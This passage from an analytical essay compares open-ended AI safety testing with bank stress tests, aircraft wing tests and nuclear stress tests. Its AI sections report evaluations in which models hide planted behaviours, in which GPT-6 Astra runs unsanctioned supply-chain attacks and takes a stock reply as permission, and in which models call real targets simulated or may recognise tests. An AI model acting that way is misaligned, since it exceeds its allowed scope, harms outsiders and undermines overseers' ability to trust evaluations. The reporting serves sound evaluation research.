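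*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an automated auditor finds hidden behaviours. The researchers planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of deferring to the user, in 56 models. The models don't admit to these behaviours when asked. The researchers then had the auditor look for them with different sets of tools. Unlike Heron's testers, the researchers knew what there was to find, so they could tell what the auditor missed. However, a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident in training.

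### The simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used an internal version of Petri on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. Models from several developers had recently attacked outsiders during tests that reached real systems by mistake, so AISI wanted to know how readily Astra would do the same. It looked for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on in order to reach a target indirectly.

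*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that each give the model a difficult hacking exercise and a list of permitted targets. In each scenario, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other language models produced everything Astra saw of the outside world, so it could not reach any real system. AISI also turned off the safeguards OpenAI normally uses to block such activity.

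A language model wrote 100 scenarios. AISI set aside the ten that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing and ran each of the other 90 five times for its main results. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never completed one.

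On the ten scenarios that AISI had set aside, Astra's rate was 52% (26 of 50 runs). It fell to 8% (4 of 49) when AISI added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as permitted was out of bounds. Astra's rate was therefore 52%, 29% or 8%, depending on which scenarios AISI used and whether the instructions included that sentence. None of these is a rate for ordinary use. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable because both models faced the same kind of scenario. The 8% is still worrying, since a plain instruction should have brought the rate to zero.

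The transcripts were at least as informative as the percentages. In the ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific step in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. Developers who leave agents to run unattended with a stock reply like this can act on the finding immediately.

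OpenAI, by contrast, found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket, a software security company, reports in its post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that in one simulation Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol.

Both sets of results can be correct, even though OpenAI was testing its own product. AISI concentrated on one difficult situation, which few of OpenAI's tasks may have resembled. OpenAI's figure is more useful to an office that wants help with routine work, while AISI's is more relevant to somebody who plans to leave Astra running unattended overnight on a frustrating task with internet access.

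AISI's exercise had no pass mark, but it was not fully open-ended either, because the testers already knew from real incidents what to look for. Souly and colleagues write that they are very unlikely to have discovered every relevant kind of bad behaviour. AISI wrote that spotting failures not seen in any earlier model is "an urgent and open technical question".

### Do contrived scenarios exaggerate the danger?

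A sceptic can fairly complain that AISI made bad behaviour more likely by giving Astra a nearly hopeless task, a history of failure and an apparent opportunity to break the rules. The model may also have treated the test as a game. Developers have made similar points about their own tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, both stressed that these artificial stress tests don't necessarily reflect behaviour in real use.

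AISI's later work gives the sceptic some support. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the scenarios on eight models. Astra attacked in 32% of runs this time, and in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. If Astra attacked because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt, the test overstates the danger.

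AISI replies that models also make such statements when they are false. In one of the tests that went wrong, Claude Mythos 5 described the real people it was attacking as simulated. OpenAI has found that models reason about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use, where the work is real. Astra's evidence was sometimes poor. It once declared a string of characters fake for being one character too short, but the researchers counted and found the length was correct. A model that can convince itself that its victims are imaginary is dangerous even if it is right in a given test.

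Souly and colleagues also argue that Astra broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real. This is true, but disobedience alone doesn't establish how much harm to expect. The argument from false statements is better, but 29.2% is still not an estimate of anything outside the simulation.

Artificial tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. However, the newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether they would behave as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether Anthropic made the models better behaved or whether the models became better at recognising the test. Anyone who dismisses the 32% because the scenario was contrived should dismiss Opus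 5.5's zero for the same reason.

More realistic tests would reduce both errors. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a method in which the auditor continues transcripts of real, harmless coding sessions, so it doesn't have to invent a whole workplace. These tests are probably less varied, because most working days contain no emergency, and testers often want to know what a model does in one.

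### When to stop searching

Deciding when to stop is manageable when testers are measuring performance on a fixed list of items. Pilditch, in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from AISI that keeps sampling items where uncertainty is high and stops sampling those where the estimate is already precise. In the paper's example of 200 items with ten planned runs each, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials. An open-ended search has no fixed list, so testers have nothing from which to calculate the remaining uncertainty.

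Critics can therefore say that any search finding nothing ended too soon. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no instance of it. UK AISI cautioned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that commits sabotage only when confident of success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly concedes that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

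The simplest way to decide when to stop is to fix a budget in the charter and report it. This prevents a company from ending the search early because it dislikes the findings or wants to avoid having any. But a fixed length such as two weeks is arbitrary, and testers can do a little better by tracking how often they find new kinds of failure. Suppose they have recorded 50 failures, and six of these are the only examples of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, gives a chance of about 6/50, or 12%, that the next failure will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that the testers keep searching in the same way, so adding a tester with different habits could make it worthless.

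The company could also plant ten faults in a copy of Heron, much as AuditBench did, and see how many its testers find. If they find only four, the search was weak, and if they find all ten, they are good at finding faults like those.

Forecasting can help decide whether more attempts of the same sort are worth paying for. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one to generate attacking prompts. They chose correctly 63% of the time, or 79% when the true results differed by a factor of more than a hundred. In close cases, their choices were only slightly better than chance.

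None of these methods can show Heron's developer that the model has no failures left. They can suggest that the same six people, using the same tools, would find little in another two weeks, in which case the company might do better to spend the money on different people.

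## Banks: scenarios that set capital and scenarios that do not

Bank supervisors test how much money a bank would lose in an imagined crisis. Some of their scenarios determine how much capital the bank must hold, while others have no automatic consequence. Supervisors in the United States and Britain have used both kinds on the same banks, so their experience shows what happens to a test when money depends on the result. (They also order attack exercises on banks' computer systems, which work differently.)

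*Capital* here means, roughly, the shareholders' money in a bank. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.

### How the US test sets capital

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests banks with more than $100 billion in assets, the largest every year and the others generally every second year. It starts by writing a "severely adverse" scenario based on American recessions since the Second World War. According to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve first chooses a path for unemployment and then fits the other economic variables to it. In the 2026 scenario, published in February (Federal Reserve, 2026), unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property loses 39% of its value.

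The Fed then uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses and income as the scenario unfolds. It expresses the bank's capital as a percentage of its *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond, and finds the lowest point this ratio reaches. The *stress capital buffer* is

starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends.

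Take an invented bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, and ignore taxes and any change in that total.

| | Amount | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | $60 billion | 12.0% |
| Projected losses up to the lowest point | $35 billion | 7.0% |
| Projected income up to the lowest point | $17 billion | 3.4% |
| Capital at the lowest point | $42 billion | 8.4% |
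| Fall in capital | $18 billion | 3.6% |
| Planned dividends, four quarters | $2 billion | 0.4% |
| Stress capital buffer | $20 billion | 4.0% |

Every bank needs a ratio of at least 4.5%, so with the buffer this one needs 8.5%, or $42.5 billion. If its capital falls below that, it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The very largest banks need more, and no bank's buffer can be below 2.5%.

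Heron's developer had a single cut-off at twelve exercises, whereas each extra billion dollars of projected loss adds a billion to the capital the bank must hold. No single loan determines whether the bank passes or fails, but the bank has a reason to dispute every billion of projected loss.

### The emergency test of 2009

In the winter of 2008–09, investors no longer knew which American banks were sound. The Fed and the Treasury tested the 19 largest against a severe scenario and published the results. Barr (2023), in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, credits the exercise with making it easier for banks to raise capital and start lending again. Barr was the Fed's vice chair for supervision when he gave the speech and had been at the Treasury in 2009, so he is not a neutral source.

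The regulators could be candid because the Treasury had promised capital to any of the 19 banks that could not raise it from investors. They announced that ten of the banks needed more capital. Without the promise, naming a weak bank could have started a run on it, and the regulators would have been tempted to find every bank healthy. In *The future of stress testing*, a speech he gave as a Bank of England official, Benjamin recalls taking part in the 2009 test while at the Fed. He attributes its success to the combination of evidence and action to increase capital.

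Congress later required the Fed to test large banks every year. In 2020 the Fed replaced a flat 2.5% portion of large banks' capital requirements with the stress capital buffer, which depends on each bank's own test result.

### Barr's case for exploratory scenarios

By October 2023, Barr thought the Fed needed more scenarios. He defined an *exploratory scenario* as one that the Fed does not use to set a bank's stress capital buffer. He did not want to make the scenario that does set the buffer much less predictable, since banks have to plan their capital and lending around it. But he said predictable scenarios stifle creativity in scenario design and leave banks less prepared for other kinds of trouble. Supervisors could vary the exploratory scenarios freely because doing so would not change any bank's capital requirement.

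He gave three reasons why one scenario was not enough. A single recession can't cover every plausible risk, and the Fed's test left out much of how losses spread between institutions. The models rely on past data, so they may fail when something new happens, such as a pandemic. And if the test covers the same risks every year, banks may neglect their own risk management and crowd into assets that the test stresses only lightly.

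His main example was the failure of three large banks in the spring of 2023. The Fed's policy required the scenario to include a rapid rise in unemployment to at least 10% and steep falls in house prices. In past recessions, those conditions came with low inflation and falling interest rates. In 2023, unemployment was low and interest rates had risen sharply, which reduced the value of the bonds that banks held.

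The example is a little weaker than it sounds, because Silicon Valley Bank, the best known of the three, had not yet been through the Fed's test, so the required scenario could not have caught its problems. The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports a speech by Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair in 2025. She said that supervisors had known about the bank's interest-rate and liquidity risks for at least nine months before it failed. They had sent the bank 54 formal findings since 2019, and none addressed those risks. Bowman is reorganising bank supervision and has a reason to stress its past faults, but if her account is right, another scenario would have shown supervisors risks they already knew about.

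### What the exploratory exercises found

The Fed had already tried one exploratory exercise, in 2022 according to Barr's speech. In the binding test, banks with large trading operations face a *global market shock*, a sudden change in thousands of prices and interest rates. The Fed added a second shock with a milder recession and higher inflation, and did not count it towards the buffer. Banks generally lost less under the second shock. But their largest counterparties, the firms that would owe them the most if a trade went wrong, differed between the two scenarios, so a supervisor who looked only at the binding test would have missed some of them.

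Barr took the smaller losses as a sign that rising inflation might not be an unexpected weakness in these banks' trading books. He also acknowledged that the exercise did not explore unrealised losses from rising interest rates, the kind that brought down Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed's exploratory scenario was designed around inflation but left out its most damaging effect on banks. An exploratory test can cover more risks than a binding one, but it can still miss risks its designers don't think to include.

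Barr planned exploratory recession and market-shock scenarios for 2024 to inform the Fed's assessments of banks' risk management. He later described wider use of multiple scenarios, including stagflation (high inflation in a stagnant economy) and the failure of large nonbank financial firms, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

Supervisors can act on a result without changing the bank's capital requirement. In 2018 the Fed's main test showed that one bank would be badly exposed to a few counterparties in the scenario. Supervisors told the bank, which promptly reduced the problem.

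The Bank of England has run exploratory scenarios since 2017 and used the results in its feedback to banks on risk management. At first it planned one every two years, alongside an annual test that helped set capital. The exploratory scenarios covered risks that don't follow the economic cycle, and in 2022 the Bank published the results of one on climate change.

Its *system-wide exploratory scenario*, published in late 2024, covered several kinds of financial firm at once. A bank, an insurer and an investment fund may each have a sensible plan for a crisis, but if they all plan to sell the same bonds, the price collapses and everyone needs more cash. Benjamin explains that the Bank ran the exercise in two rounds to study how such actions combine. For example, forced sales could make a shock worse, and a fund short of cash could withdraw money from another fund. He says the exercise revealed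 vulnerabilities that tests of a single sector would have missed. Testing AI models one at a time could miss similar vulnerabilities if agents from different developers work in the same markets or computer networks.

By then the Bank's capital test had become less informative, because supervisors learn little about which bank to worry about when every bank passes. Benjamin says that since 2016 no participating bank had needed to submit a plan for raising capital because of a test. He takes this as a sign that the banks are now much stronger. Their capital has certainly grown, but they had also had years to learn how to do well on the test.

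The Bank of England therefore decided to run the full capital test every second year. In other years it can use "desk-based" tests, in which its own staff do the modelling and the banks have much less work. It ran a desk-based test in 2024, which allowed it to try two scenarios instead of one: a collapse in demand with falling interest rates, and a supply shock with rising ones. It kept the exploratory exercises but dropped their fixed two-year schedule.

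Supervisors can also run a *reverse stress test*, which starts from a given loss and works backwards to scenarios that would cause it. In 2020 the Bank of England asked how much worse the pandemic would have to get before banks lost as much capital as in its 2019 scenario. In a recent reverse test, the European Central Bank had 110 banks develop their own scenarios for a geopolitical shock. ABBL's *ECB reverse stress test puts geopolitical risk into focus* (2026) reports that the banks generally wrote meaningful scenarios that reflected their individual weaknesses. Letting banks write the scenarios avoids applying the same recession to all of them, but a bank will probably leave out any weakness it has overlooked.

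### The US rules of September 2026

American banks had complained for years that the Fed's stress test was secretive and unpredictable, and in December 2024 industry groups sued. On 30 September 2026, the Fed's board voted six to one to approve two final rules reforming the test (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr, who had stayed on the board as a governor, cast the vote against.

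Under the first rule, the Fed will invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. Under the second, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its two most recent results. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* explains that averaging will start in 2028, so that the Fed uses only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on. The Fed expects the two rules to reduce year-to-year changes in capital requirements by about half, with little effect on total capital.

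Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. A two-year average changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. If a bank's results vary randomly and independently around a steady level, that difference is typically as large as the difference between consecutive results, so averaging halves the typical change in the buffer.

But some changes in the results are real warnings. Suppose the invented bank's result rises from 3.0% one year to 4.0% the next because it has made riskier loans. With averaging, its buffer is 3.5%, so it needs $17.5 billion on top of the minimum instead of $20 billion. The rest of the increase takes effect a year later, and the loans could go bad before then.

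It is unclear whether the Fed will continue with exploratory scenarios. Its new rules mostly concern the test that sets capital. In September 2026, shortly before the vote, Bowman said the Fed meant to use stress testing to inform supervisors privately about possible weaknesses (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*). She also wanted examiners and banks to discuss the results of the banks' own tests, and saw "tremendous value in comparing notes". Supervisors could explore a good deal this way, but outsiders would not see the results, and examiners would rely partly on scenarios the banks had chosen.

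The new rules add a feature of the earlier experiment to the binding test. Banks with large trading operations face two market shocks every year, and only the larger loss counts. This makes it harder for banks to do well by preparing for only one set of market conditions. The Fed has adopted this feature while making the rest of the test more predictable.

The 2026 test fits Barr's definition of an exploratory scenario in that its results set no capital requirement. The Fed had frozen the banks' buffers until 2027 to allow time for public comment on its models. This left it free to test a different kind of risk, but it used the usual severe recession. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in June that all 32 banks stayed above their capital minimum despite projected loan losses of more than $708 billion, and that their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

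### Should banks see the test in advance?

The Fed argues that disclosure helps banks plan, because they know how much capital a new line of business will require, and that they may then lend more to households and firms. Outsiders can also find mistakes in a model only if they can read it. Bowman's stated reason for freezing the buffers was the chance to correct such mistakes. The banks also argue that the law requires disclosure. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations recommend revisions to Fed stress test proposal* (2026) reports that six associations welcomed "the transparency and public comment that the law requires" and asked for comment on every change to the models, however small.

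Those who want to keep some secrecy worry that banks will exploit what they learn. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6% in a real crisis, but the Fed's model predicts 8% for one and 4% for the other. If the invented bank moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second, its projected losses and required capital each fall by $400 million, though its real risk hasn't changed. If thirty banks make the same move, they all become more exposed to the kind of loan whose losses the model underestimates.

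Barr has a related objection to public comment. Banks have an incentive to tell the Fed where its model overestimates losses, but not where it underestimates them. Even if each correction is justified, the process removes only the overestimates. Reg Report's *Fed governor criticizes proposed changes to stress testing* (2025) quotes him on the resulting "one-way ratchet" that weakens capital requirements. I think this is his best argument, because it holds even if the banks are honest. The Fed could respond by paying independent researchers to look for underestimates.

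Two Democrats in Congress, Maxine Waters and Elizabeth Warren, defended unpredictable stress tests in a letter to Bowman. ABA Banking Journal's *Congressional Democrats accuse Fed of ‘gutting’ stress tests* (2026) quotes them as calling unpredictability a key feature of stress testing, since real financial shocks come without notice. This is a good reason to use surprising scenarios but a weaker reason to let capital requirements change unexpectedly every year, because a bank can learn to handle an unexpected crisis without such changes.

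Whether banks can prepare for a scenario also depends on when it is disclosed. The Fed's proposal would have tested banks on their balance sheets of 30 September instead of 31 December, and the associations objected that this would make the results more volatile. The Fed published its draft scenarios for 2026 in October, too late for a bank to rearrange its September balance sheet in response. But if the scenario hardly changes from year to year, banks have already had a year to prepare.

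There is little evidence on how much banks exploit a predictable test, despite strong opinions about it. In 2023 Barr described this as a possible danger but gave no measurement of it. He cited a study which found that banks subject to the Fed's test were less exposed to common risks, roughly the opposite of crowding into the same assets. But the study appeared in 2020, when the Fed still kept much of its models secret, so it can't show what banks will do under full disclosure.

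In a statement published in April by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr said that official stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies that the US government rescued in 2008, had missed the companies' growing risks. He used this example to show how models can become outdated when every change has to go through a lengthy public process. The warning is serious, but it rests on a single case, and before 2008 many people who were free to change their models also failed to foresee the housing crash.

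The 2026 results don't settle the question either, because the banks may have done well due to their strength or their familiarity with the recession in the test. Soon afterwards they paid shareholders a record amount in dividends and buybacks, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If the test missed a risk, the banks now have less capital to absorb the losses.

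Several critics have concluded that the Fed should stop using the test to set capital. Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw the tests at the Fed from 2009 to 2017, argued in a 2024 paper that transparency makes the tests predictable, which leads to gaming. According to the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and disagrees with him, he concludes that this threat may justify ending the binding capital charge. Barr also called for separating the test from capital requirements in September 2025, Banking Dive reports. The Financial Services Forum, another lobby group for large banks, rejects Tarullo's proposals in *Stress Testing and Star Chambers* because it thinks they would add needless uncertainty to capital rules.

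Separating stress tests from capital requirements would let supervisors change the scenarios as often as they liked. But they would need another way to set the capital buffer, and a flat rate like the old 2.5% applies equally to careful and reckless banks. In 2023 Barr supported using one predictable scenario to set capital and several others that don't, which keeps more of the benefits of both approaches. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre in London, makes similar recommendations. It generally favours more disclosure but warns that there can be too much because of strategic behaviour, and it urges supervisors to use exploratory scenarios more.

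### What carries over to AI

An AI developer faces the same conflict between a predictable test and a surprising one. If Heron's developer replaces the forty hacking exercises every month, it can't compare one model with the next, and its engineers don't know what they have to achieve. If it keeps the exercises for years, the engineers will learn to get models past them, intentionally or not. As Barr proposed, the developer can keep the threshold check fairly stable while the second team changes its questions as often as it likes. It can also publish how the check works but keep the exercises secret, which is easier for a hacking test than for a recession scenario that every bank has to model.

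The Bank of England's arrangement also suggests how each kind of test can inform the other. Benjamin says that a desk-based test might first examine a risk that the Bank later adds to its capital scenario, and that a weakness found in the capital test might be studied in an exploratory one. Heron's developer could likewise turn the password failure into a threshold check that binds only later models, whose engineers would know about the requirement.

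The biggest difference is that bank losses are measured in a common unit. A property crash, a rogue trader and a failed hedge fund all cost a bank dollars, and the same capital can absorb any of these losses. Supervisors can therefore compare very different scenarios and respond to all of them with one requirement. Nobody can add Heron's three unauthorised logins to its score on a virology test. The developer also cannot cover both risks by increasing a general reserve of safety, because a filter that blocks questions about viruses does not protect passwords.

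Even in banking, capital as a common unit doesn't capture every risk. Benjamin points out that Credit Suisse passed many stress tests and that a lack of capital did not cause its failure. AI developers have no common unit, so they have to decide case by case how serious each exploratory finding is and what would fix it.

Supervisors also have a long record of past recessions and losses to build scenarios from, while a developer has at most a few years of incidents, mostly involving weaker models than the one it is testing. In 2009 the Treasury promised capital to banks that the tests showed were short of it. Nobody has made AI developers a similar promise, so a developer that finds a serious failure has to bear the cost of a delayed release itself.

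## Aircraft, nuclear plants and cars: tests beyond the legal requirement

A new airliner can't carry passengers until its maker shows that the wings can bear a certain load. A nuclear plant has to withstand a flood of a certain height, and a car has to protect its occupants in certain crashes. Manufacturers, regulators and insurers often run *beyond-requirement tests*, which go further than the law or certification requires. These tests are useful in all three industries, but how much an AI developer can copy depends on whether AI has anything comparable to a load, a flood or a crash.

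### Loading a wing until it breaks

The *limit load* is the greatest load that engineers expect a part of an aircraft to meet in service, for example in extreme turbulence or a hard landing. The *ultimate load* is normally 1.5 times as large, so a wing expected to bear at most 100 tonnes would have an ultimate load of 150 tonnes. *Strength and deformation* (2010), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the structure to carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

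Boeing tested the wings of its 777 in 1995 and kept increasing the load after they had met the requirement of 150% of the limit load. The wings broke at 154%, according to the caption of Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. Up to 150%, the test was a pass-or-fail check. The extra load let Boeing find out how much spare strength the wings had and which part would fail.

Where a wing breaks can matter more than the exact load. FlightGlobal describes a later test of the Boeing 787's wing box, the main structure inside the wing. Engineers raised the load in 10% steps until it reached 130% of the limit load, then increased it steadily until the structure failed somewhere above 150%. Boeing didn't disclose the figure, but the head of 787 development said the wing had failed where the engineers expected. If it had failed elsewhere at the same load, it would still have passed, but the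 engineers would have had reason to doubt the calculations they also rely on for conditions they never test.

Paul Alp's aviation case study for Microsoft lists four purposes of testing: to help develop a design, to verify that it works and is robust, to show the authorities that it complies with the rules, and to confirm that each aircraft built matches the approved design. A single test that breaks a wing can serve the first three purposes. The fourth needs separate inspections, because the tested wing is never flown.

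### How Airbus certified a wing that broke early

Airbus had a worse result with the A380. On 14 February 2006, the wing ruptured at 1.45 times the limit load during a ground test in Toulouse. An agency report carried by AviationPros, *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006), says the test had bent the wingtip upward by 24.3 feet. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) adds that both wings had carried the limit load before they cracked at the same moment, between the engines.

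The A380 wing fell about 3% short of the ultimate load, and the 777 wing exceeded it by about 3%. Both wings could bear far more than the loads expected in service. AIN suggests that efforts to save weight may have left Airbus no margin for error. Airlines pay to carry every extra kilogram of wing on every flight, so engineers have a reason to aim only slightly above the requirement, and a small error can then leave the wing below it.

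Airbus strengthened the wing instead of breaking a second one. Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of its majority owner EADS, insisted the following month that "the static test of the wing will not be redone", FlightGlobal reported. *A380 modification because of the test results*, a Flight International article copied to an aviation forum under that title, says that the company added strips to the stringers, the stiffeners that run along the wing, making each aircraft 30 kg heavier.

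Kingsley-Jones reports in Flight International that Airbus was already fitting interim modifications to the first aircraft for Singapore Airlines while it worked on a permanent redesign. An Airbus engineer he quotes said the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had not yet approved these modifications but had reviewed the company's analysis and approved its approach. EASA was able to certify the A380 in December 2006 because, as Alp notes, a manufacturer may sometimes show compliance by analysis instead of by a test.

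Although the wing had failed a required test, it was reasonable for Airbus to certify the repair by calculation. The calculations had predicted the breaking point to within about 3%, the weakness was local, and Airbus only had to show that a stronger wing would bear slightly more. If the wing had broken at 110%, it would not have been reasonable to trust the same calculations. A sceptic could still object that Forgeard had aircraft to sell and ruled out a second test while engineers were still studying the rupture.

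Breaking a new wing once also reveals little about wear. Boeing ran a separate fatigue test on the 777 until 1997, using 100 hydraulic actuators to simulate flights, gusts and landings, according to its *777 Quality Information*. Gulf News' *Cracks in key wing-spar structure raise fresh safety concerns for A380 fleet* reports that EASA ordered urgent inspections of A380s after routine maintenance found cracks in a beam that runs along the wing. Airbus said it would inspect 16 aircraft, five of them immediately.

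### Measuring the margin of an AI model

An AI developer can measure a margin in much the same way when it has a quantity to increase. Heron solved seven hacking exercises with ten attempts at each, and solving twelve would have triggered stronger safeguards. The company could keep adding attempts until Heron solves twelve. If that takes eighty attempts per exercise, Heron has an eightfold margin in attempts. A model that needs only eleven has almost no margin, although both would have passed the original check. The company can repeat this test as often as it likes, since running a copy of Heron costs much less than a wing.

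But that eightfold margin applies only to the number of attempts. The company can't use it to predict how Heron would do with better hacking tools or after further training. Engineers can calculate how the different kinds of load on a wing combine, but nobody knows how to convert eighty attempts into an equivalent amount of training.

Tests of behaviour are harder to rank by severity than tests of ability. A new wing that holds 150 tonnes will also hold 120 tonnes applied in the same way, so one severe test covers the milder ones. Heron's developer can't assume the same when testing whether Heron uses stray passwords. If the developer makes the repair jobs increasingly urgent, Heron might leave the password alone in the most urgent job, perhaps because it looks like a test, but use it in a routine one. The UK AI Security Institute reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of simulated attacks from 52% to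 8% by adding one sentence to the instructions, a change that would be hard to place on any scale of severity.

Flight testers approach an aircraft's design limits step by step, starting with a first flight that is often just a take-off, a circuit and a landing (Breaking Defense, 2023). Their results determine the limits for ordinary operators. The article warns that an AI system's limits may involve many more dimensions, and may keep changing if the system goes on learning. Even a model that doesn't learn after release can face new conditions when a customer connects it to new tools.

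*Certified Safe* (2024) nevertheless proposes certifying advanced AI models using a process based on US aircraft certification. During training, the regulator and the developer would draw up a list of requirements and experiments to show that the model meets each one. The developer could not release the model until it met every requirement. Two of the main obstacles, according to the paper, are writing a complete list and designing experiments reliable enough to support it.

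A regulator of AI would also find it much harder to do what EASA did in 2006. Airbus's engineers could predict where their wing would break to within a few per cent, whereas Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare model failures were sometimes off by more than a factor of ten. Retraining Heron to leave passwords alone might also change how it handles other instructions, whereas reinforcing a wing doesn't change the landing gear. If a model narrowly fails a check, its developer should therefore retest it after the repair, including on behaviour the repair wasn't meant to affect.

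### What a nuclear plant must withstand

The *design basis* of a nuclear plant is the set of conditions that regulations require it to withstand. US rules require designers to consider the worst natural events recorded around the site and to add a margin, because the records are short and imprecise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) explains that for floods, this margin has historically come from cautious assumptions within the analysis. Without a fixed factor like the 1.5 used for aircraft, it is hard to tell how much worse a flood could get before it endangered the plant.

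A *beyond-design-basis event* is an event that designers did not fully evaluate because they thought it too unlikely, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami more than 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out most of its power. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave the area.

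An event can exceed a plant's design basis through bad luck or because the design basis was wrong. George Apostolakis, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote in 2011 that there was growing evidence that Fukushima's designers had not properly used the historical record of tsunamis. If so, the plant needed a better requirement more than a larger margin above the existing one.

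### The European stress tests

Two weeks after the earthquake, the leaders of the EU's member states asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the union. National regulators defined this "stress test" as a targeted reassessment of safety margins in light of Fukushima. The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012) describes how it worked. Fifteen EU countries took part voluntarily, along with Switzerland and Ukraine.

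The plants' operators had to examine earthquakes, floods and extreme weather, and then the loss, from any cause, of electrical power or of the *ultimate heat sink*, usually the sea or river that carries away the reactor's heat. They also had to describe what they would do if the fuel was damaged anyway.

They finished their own assessments in October 2011. National regulators reviewed them by the end of the year and could order improvements. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries then read the national reports and sent over 2,000 questions, and teams of eight visited each country. None of these reviewers could review their own country's plants.

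The reviewers were particularly interested in *cliff-edge effects*, in which a slightly worse event causes a much worse outcome. For example, water may rise two metres without doing any harm, then reach the emergency generators' room after another ten centimetres. Operators can find such a point only by raising the imagined flood above the design basis until something fails, as Boeing did with the load on its wing. Very few national reports included this analysis in the form specified, possibly because there was so little time.

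The European Commission's *comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reports no sign that any plant failed to comply with its licence, and says national regulators saw no technical reason to shut any plant. It also reports that practically all of the plants needed improvements, which a test of compliance alone would not have shown. In four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or the heat sink. Ten reactors had no earthquake instruments on site.

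The Commission also found that many plants had still not carried out measures countries had agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Using French figures, it estimated that the new improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor.

WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, published the conclusions of a study for Greenpeace by Antonia Wenisch and Oda Becker. Wenisch and Becker criticised the tests for having no pass or fail criteria and said the people who carried out and checked them were not impartial. They were right that the tests could not establish whether a plant was safe enough to run. The tests also left out terrorism, which a separate group studied, and the evacuation of nearby towns.

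But a pass mark would probably have made the exercise worse at finding weaknesses. Regulators had a few months to compare more than 130 reactors of different designs, and would have had to choose a limit before knowing what was normal. An operator that faced closure for reporting less than an hour of reserve would also have had a strong reason to look for a more favourable calculation. The stronger complaint is about bias, because the operators wrote the first assessments of their own plants and outside reviewers could question an omission only if they noticed it.

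### How lessons from Fukushima became a US rule

A task force that the NRC set up soon after the accident reported in July 2011. It found no imminent danger from US plants but made 12 recommendations. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare to cope indefinitely without its permanently installed AC power supply. It also ordered plants to install reliable water-level gauges in their spent fuel pools, where used fuel has to stay cool. On the same day it told the plants to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with modern methods.

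The NRC later turned the orders into a general rule, 10 CFR 50.155, which took effect in September 2019. Operators must assume that an unspecified natural event has cut off all AC power and normal access to the heat sink, and must have a strategy for keeping the reactor core and the spent fuel cool and the containment intact. They must also train staff and arrange for help from outside the site.

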